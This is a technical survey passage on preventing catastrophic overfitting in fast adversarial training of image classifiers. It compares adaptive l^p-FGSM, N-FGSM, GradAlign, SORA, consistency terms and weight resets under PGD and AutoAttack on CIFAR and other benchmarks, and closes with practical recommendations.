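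### Choosing β and the late collapse on CIFAR-100

In the common benchmark, Mehouachi and Jabari trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and chose 0.04 using 1,000 validation images. None of the three CIFAR-10 runs at this value collapsed.

They then used the same β on CIFAR-100, where the method overfitted catastrophically late in training, leaving the final weights with little robustness. The reported accuracy doesn't reflect this, because the benchmark tests the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, and those checkpoints came from before the collapse. The selected checkpoints reached 29.86% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 57.06% on unaltered images.

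Mehouachi and Jabari conclude that CIFAR-100 needs a larger β. They had used 0.1 in their WideResNet runs on that dataset. Adding a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the network's output also kept training stable on CIFAR-100 with β still at 0.04, but the method's main attraction is that it needs neither noise nor an extra penalty.

The rule of thumb for p makes the CIFAR-100 collapse less surprising. A β of 0.04 corresponds to a p of about 26, and training with a fixed p on CIFAR-100 had failed at p = 16 and above. A β of 0.1 corresponds to p = 11, which is below that limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit was somewhere between about p = 16 and p = 32, so the chosen β of 0.04 falls within the uncertain range. The match is only approximate because the networks and schedules differed, and the stable CIFAR-10 runs at β = 0.01 do not fit this pattern at all.

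The adaptive method therefore replaces the search for p with a search for β, and the best β also depends on the dataset. If a fixed-p sweep already exists, 1/(p − 1) at the highest stable p gives a starting value, which is about 0.07 for a p just below 16. Without a sweep, one can start at 0.1 and lower β as long as training remains stable, since too large a β reduces robustness somewhat but too small a β can eliminate nearly all of it. Like a fixed p, β should be chosen by evaluating the final weights of full-length runs.

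A new search for β is needed when the radius ε changes, because the rule does not lower p as ε grows. One is also needed when the image size changes, because the same β gives a similar p on larger images but a shorter step relative to FGSM's, which may allow a smaller β.

### Revised claims

In the first version of their paper, released in May 2025, Mehouachi and Jabari claimed "superior adversarial robustness across all perturbation levels" on ImageNet, although FGSM and N-FGSM had both done better at 2/255. In the current version, they call the method's robustness competitive, which fits its mixed results at small radii.

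The authors also weakened their claim about PR1 and the entropy gap. In May 2025 they said the two measures predicted a collapse, and they now say the measures track its onset. Their plots support the weaker claim, since the sharp changes in the measures coincide with the collapse. Predicting a collapse would require a signal that reliably comes before it, and none of the per-epoch statistics Pan tried gave a consistent warning.

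The earlier paper stated that sufficiently weak noise always raises the expected alignment between a gradient and its signs. This is false when the noise is weaker than every coordinate, so the current lemma adds a condition that excludes such cases. The earlier paper also used a reversed inequality to prove that a finite p brings the perturbation closer to the gradient than FGSM does. The result is correct, and the current proof establishes it.

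Mehouachi and Jabari's abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, has the strongest wording in its title, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They limit their starting observation, that collapse occurs mainly under l-infinity and not l2, to small perturbations. That limit is necessary because single-step l2 training also collapses at a large enough radius. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the adaptive method collapsed because β was too small, so the title's "prevents" needs a similar limit.

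## Testing the trained model and comparing remedies

A comparison of remedies depends heavily on how the models are tested, because a weak attack or a favorably chosen checkpoint can make a collapsed run look robust.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the norm, the radius and the colour scale of the test attack before training. For an l-infinity threat at 8/255, every network faces the same l-infinity attacks, whether its training step used p = 4, p = 32 or FGSM.
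2. Set some training images aside, and use only those to choose p, β and the checkpoint. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse but not to separate settings that differ by a point.
3. Run PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts on the test images.
4. Run AutoAttack on the same weights and the same images.
5. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and report every run as well as the average.
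6. Test both the last weights and the best checkpoint.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these targets particular wrong classes. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail even though the network is not robust. Two of Pan's collapsed networks kept about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. On his healthy networks, FAB and Square Attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points, so the two PGD versions are enough for trial runs.

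Attacking at smaller radii is another check that takes little compute. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plots the FGSM accuracy of a collapsed network against step size. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so a rising curve is a sign of failure.

Three runs without a collapse are weak evidence of stability, because the one-sided 95% upper limit on the collapse rate is still 63%. The limit is 53% for four runs, as Pan points out for his own results, and it takes 29 runs without a collapse to bring it below 10%. Averages can also be misleading when results vary widely, because the average may not resemble any of the runs. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report an average AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% for ELLE, a penalty on local non-linearity,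 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs.

Early stopping can hide a collapse. The FastAT Benchmark tests only the best checkpoints, and plain FGSM training gets 37.28% there under AutoAttack. When Pan repeated the training under the same protocol, it collapsed around epoch 20 of 100. The same method on the same architecture scored 0.00% in Teymourian and colleagues' tests.

The best checkpoint is a usable network, but an early collapse still lowers its accuracy because the run never benefits from the low learning rates at the end of the schedule. Also reporting results for the last weights shows whether the method was stable or depended on early stopping. If the best checkpoint is an average of earlier weights, its batch-normalization statistics may need recomputing before the test. Pan found that averaged weights with outdated statistics did no better than chance.

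### AutoAttack results for adaptive l^p-FGSM

Mehouachi and Jabari ran AutoAttack on WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with β = 0.01 for the adaptive method. Each cell in the table shows accuracy under PGD-50-10 followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, both from the same paper.

| Radius | Adaptive l^p-FGSM | N-FGSM | FGSM with random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.84% / 76.14% | 81.42% / 73.14% | 80.91% / 71.47% |
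| 4/255 | 69.62% / 62.12% | 69.10% / 59.81% | 68.24% / 54.85% |
| 8/255 | 51.31% / 42.43% | 49.51% / 41.65% | 0.00% / 35.77% |
| 12/255 | 41.09% / 32.13% | 36.82% / 30.17% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| 16/255 | 37.16% / 25.89% | 25.11% / 22.50% | 0.00% / 0.00% |

The two sets of results must come from different networks, because the same networks could not produce the random-start result at 8/255. If PGD finds a damaging perturbation for every test image, the true robust accuracy is zero, and AutoAttack, which includes stronger versions of PGD, would be very unlikely to fail on more than a third of the images.

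The accuracies on unaltered images confirm this for the other methods. At 8/255, N-FGSM has 81.64% in the PGD results and 74.73% in the AutoAttack results, while the adaptive method has 81.67% and 79.81%. The paper does not explain the difference. The AutoAttack networks may have been trained on a different schedule, or the random-start ones may come from checkpoints saved before a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28 with a random start at this radius, and it collapsed to 0.00% under AutoAttack, so the 35.77% is the more surprising of the two figures.

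Mehouachi and Jabari compare 51.31% with 42.43% directly and attribute the difference to AutoAttack's complementary attacks. The 8.9-point gap could indicate gradient masking, but N-FGSM has a similar gap of 7.9 points. Some of each gap may also come from the differences in training.

The FastAT Benchmark gives a cleaner estimate because it runs both attacks on the same checkpoints. There, AutoAttack accuracy is 5.2 points below 50-step PGD accuracy for the adaptive method, 5.3 for N-FGSM, 4.9 for GradAlign and 3.7 for multi-step training with weight averaging. The adaptive method's gap is therefore normal for single-step training. The gap is 13.1 points for SSAT, another single-step method, and 18 points for one of Pan's collapsed networks.

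The choice of attack also affects the size of the method's measured advantage. At 16/255, the adaptive method leads N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. At 8/255, its AutoAttack lead is 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. At 2/255, it leads by 3.0 points under AutoAttack, although N-FGSM was ahead under PGD. Mehouachi and Jabari give no AutoAttack results for GradAlign or ZeroGrad in this setting, so the adaptive method's large leads over those two methods at 16/255 were measured only under PGD.

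### The FastAT Benchmark

Published accuracies are hard to compare because papers use different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all the same way. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used ResNet-18, 100 epochs, label smoothing, weight averaging, a radius of 8/255 and three seeds, with no extra data. Mehouachi and Jabari then ran their method with the same code, changing only the attack step of the FGSM implementation.

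They also tested a combined method. It adds uniform noise of up to the radius to the image, takes the adaptive l^p step from that noisy point x₀ and does not clip the result back into the ball. The training loss includes a consistency term:

L = ℓ(f(x_adv), y) + 10 · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x₀)‖₂² / C

Here ℓ is the usual loss, x_adv is the attacked image, f gives the logits (the network's raw scores for the C classes) and y is the correct class. The last term penalizes differences between the network's scores for the noisy image and for the attacked one.

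All results in the table are for CIFAR-10 except those in the CIFAR-100 column. Time is relative to plain FGSM training.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 1.47 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 1.31 |
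| Adaptive l^p-FGSM, noisy start, consistency term | 78.23% | 56.12% | 49.62% | 26.40% | 1.42 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% | 26.20% | 0.91 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive l^p-FGSM | 82.18% | 51.97% | 46.77% | 24.27% | 1.02 |
| FGSM, noisy start, consistency term | 71.14% | 52.54% | 45.96% | – | 1.40 |
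| ZeroGrad | 75.85% | 51.06% | 45.94% | 25.00% | 0.96 |
| Multi-step PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 3.48 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |

Replacing the FGSM step with the adaptive one raises AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points and adds almost no training time. Some of this gain comes from avoiding the collapse, so that training can run to the end of the schedule. Among methods that take about as long, N-FGSM is one point more robust than the adaptive method, and FGSM-RS-CS, which blends perturbation strategies to smooth convergence, is almost two points more robust. The adaptive method has the highest accuracy of the three on unaltered images, 3.6 points above N-FGSM. On CIFAR-100, its 24.27% accuracy comes from checkpoints saved before the late collapse.

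The combined method has the highest accuracy of any method under 50-step PGD, but four of the benchmark's single-step methods are slightly more accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a larger gap than for the adaptive method alone, so PGD somewhat overestimates its robustness. LIET is slightly more robust than the combined method on both datasets and takes less time. On unaltered images, the combined method is 2.6 points more accurate than LIET on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

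Running the same method with an FGSM step shows how much the norm contributes. With one seed, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and the best checkpoint, from epoch 33, reached only 39.21% under AutoAttack. With the other two seeds, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.34%, 0.3 points below the l^p version. The two steps therefore give almost the same robustness when neither collapses. The l^p step's advantages are about three points of accuracy on unaltered images and possibly better stability. The evidence for better stability is weak because only one of the three FGSM runs collapsed, compared with none of the three l^p runs, and a single collapse would fall in the FGSM group half the time by chance. The l^p step was also shorter, so the differences may not come from the norm alone.

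Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training with much less computation. Whether they surpass it depends largely on which multi-step result they are compared with. Weight averaging raises the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points and makes it the most robust method in the benchmark on both CIFAR datasets. It leads LIET by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.1 points and takes 40% of the time.

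N-FGSM needs at least as much computation as FGSM but has a relative time of 0.97, so the timings are probably uncertain by several percent and small differences between them mean little. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, but they have released the code and configurations for every method.

### How noise and gradient-alignment penalties work

N-FGSM draws noise from a wider range than the attack radius, takes an FGSM step from the noisy image and leaves out the clipping that normally follows. Mehouachi and Jabari used noise of up to twice the radius. With a step of ε, the total perturbation is then about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's if the noise does not affect the signs of the gradient. Training stays stable at this length, which fits Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that turning the perturbation towards random noise, without shortening it, can prevent a collapse. The noise also changes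 from epoch to epoch, so the network cannot learn a response to one fixed perturbation. N-FGSM needs no additional gradients, but the network trains on noisier images, which may be why it classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than a network trained with the adaptive norm.

GradAlign penalizes low gradient alignment, which keeps the loss close to linear within the ball and the single step close to the worst perturbation, but it is slow. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds per run, while multi-step PGD with averaging took 28,573. GradAlign was also less robust, with 17.87% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 19.77%. Given its training time, there is little reason to prefer it to more attack steps.

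ZeroGrad, which leaves out the smallest gradient coordinates, adds almost no computation. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the adaptive norm. Teymourian and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 0.00% on a WideResNet-28, while N-FGSM reached 45.26%. A remedy that works on a ResNet-18 may therefore fail on a wider network trained with the same data and radius.

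### Adaptive step sizes and SORA

Adaptive step-size methods keep the sign direction but change how far the attack moves. An earlier method, ATAS, sets the step size from the length of each image's gradient. SORA uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where the loss would peak along the step.

Write g for the gradient at the randomly perturbed starting point and g′ for the gradient at the attacked image. Along the direction sign(g), the loss initially rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁, and at the end of the step it rises at a rate of sign(g)·g′. The ratio of these rates is 1 if the loss is linear and falls as the loss levels off. For a quadratic loss, a ratio of 0.5 after a given step means that the peak is twice as far away as the step's end. SORA keeps a moving average v of this ratio over recent batches and sets the largest step to

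α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

If v is 1 or more, α* is at its upper limit of 2ε. At a radius of 8/255, α* stays at that limit as long as v is above 0.68, and it drops to 0.04, or about 10/255, when v is 0.5. Each coordinate then gets its own random step between 0 and α*.

The estimate takes no additional passes through the network. Training already computes gradients at the attacked image to update the weights, and extending that calculation by one layer gives g′. Teymourian and colleagues call the cosine between g and g′ PertAlign. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. They suggest using it to decide when to switch temporarily to a multi-step attack, which would avoid frequent PGD tests.

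On CIFAR-10, SORA performs about as well as N-FGSM. With ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 43.97% for SORA, 43.96% for N-FGSM and 46.46% for ten-step PGD training. SORA used the maximum step for almost all of a CIFAR-10 run, so its adaptation had very little effect. The attack was essentially a random start followed by random step sizes averaging ε, and the random sizes alone turn the step about 30 degrees away from the sign vector.

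The adaptation made a difference on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. The table shows results for PreActResNet-18, and its last column lists the number of gradient computations per weight update.

| Method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 2 |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% | 2, plus the penalty |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 2 |
| Two-step PGD | 83.49% | 40.84% | 3 |
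| Ten-step PGD | 77.62% | 50.70% | 11 |

Removing the curvature-based step size reduced SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD on this dataset from 45.56% to 17.23%, which is good evidence that the step size prevents some collapses. But training with one more attack step gave an AutoAttack accuracy about five percentage points higher than SORA's, using 50% more gradients.

Teymourian and colleagues say that SORA consistently matches or surpasses the best fast methods with one set of hyperparameters, but their results include exceptions. With a WideResNet-28 on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA had 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM, though SORA's accuracy on unaltered images was six points higher. SORA did avoid a near-total loss of robustness on every dataset they tried.

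These scores are not comparable with the FastAT results. N-FGSM with a ResNet-18 reaches 47.77% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark and 43.96% in the SORA study, so the training protocol alone changes the score by almost four points. Neither study compares SORA with the adaptive norm.

### Consistency terms

With a consistency term, the network's outputs change less in the direction of the perturbation, and a collapse is no longer an easy way to lower the training loss. The strongest single-step methods in the benchmark use some version of this term. LIET compares the two sets of predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, and also removes label information during training. NuAT puts the logit differences for a batch into a matrix and penalizes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

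The weight of the regularization term can matter more than its form. NuAT has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the benchmark's single-step methods on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on CIFAR-100. Pan found that a method combining a nuclear-norm term with a squared difference of logits was also sensitive to the weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 11.2% with a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0, the value that worked on CIFAR-10, and 27.15% with a weight of 1.25 and a stronger squared-difference term.

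Pan argues that the term should compare the attacked image with the unaltered one. He says that comparing it with the attack's noisy starting point rewards the network for flattening the gradient that the attack uses, which encourages gradient masking. The evidence for this is mixed. One of his own runs with the noisy starting point reached 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Mehouachi and Jabari's combined method, which also uses that starting point, reached 49.62% over three stable runs.

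### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan's remedy follows from his weight-drift explanation. After each epoch, he measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If it is more than eight points below its previous best, he resets the model to the moving average of its weights, which usually stays robust for longer, and continues training from there. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five.

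With these resets, Pan's method reached 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four seeds, almost the same as multi-step PGD with averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training. The reset does not make a healthy run more robust. Two of four runs without it collapsed, and the other two reached 50.67%. When the reset was available, three of four runs never needed it, and the fourth recovered and finished at 50.61%.

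The reset has to come early. With the same seed but a threshold of ten points, it came one epoch later, after the average was damaged, and the network ended at 7.94%. The average must also stay robust, which it does not in plain FGSM training. The reset gave only 38.34% there, about the same as the benchmark's best FGSM checkpoint.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the main runs never triggered a reset. Pan's results on those datasets, 27.15% and 20.47%, therefore come from his consistency terms. Both are higher than the results for multi-step PGD with averaging. It is not known whether a reset would help the adaptive norm recover from its late collapse on CIFAR-100. That would depend on whether the model's averaged weights were still robust when the collapse began.

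### Choosing between a new norm, a combination and more steps

For an l-infinity threat, these results suggest the following order of decisions:

1. If the job is to train one final network and the compute is available, use multi-step PGD with weight averaging. It takes about 3.5 times as long as FGSM, but there is no p or β to choose.
2. If many runs are necessary, train with plain FGSM first, for the full schedule and with several seeds. If the last weights stay robust, there is no collapse to cure. In the WideResNet results, FGSM at 4/255 reached 61.58% under AutoAttack, only half a point less than the adaptive norm.
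3. If FGSM collapses, try the adaptive norm alone, together with an FGSM step of the same length. If both work equally well, keep the shorter FGSM step, which is simpler. The new norm is enough if it is stable with every seed and the application can give up about three points of AutoAttack accuracy compared with the best single-step methods. It is most attractive when accuracy on unaltered images matters and the training should stay free of noise and additional loss terms.
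4. Combine the norm with a noisy start and a consistency term if the norm alone is stable but not robust enough, or if it still collapses after an increase in β. This adds about 40% to the training time. LIET belongs in the same comparison, since it is at least as robust and somewhat faster in the benchmark.
5. Pay for more attack steps if any seed still collapses or if tuning has used up the time saved. The same applies to images very unlike the standard benchmarks, where published settings may fail. Two-step PGD is a reasonable first trial because it needs only three gradients per update instead of two. It was much more robust than N-FGSM on PathMNIST but slightly less robust on CIFAR-10. If it is stable but too weak, use seven or ten steps.
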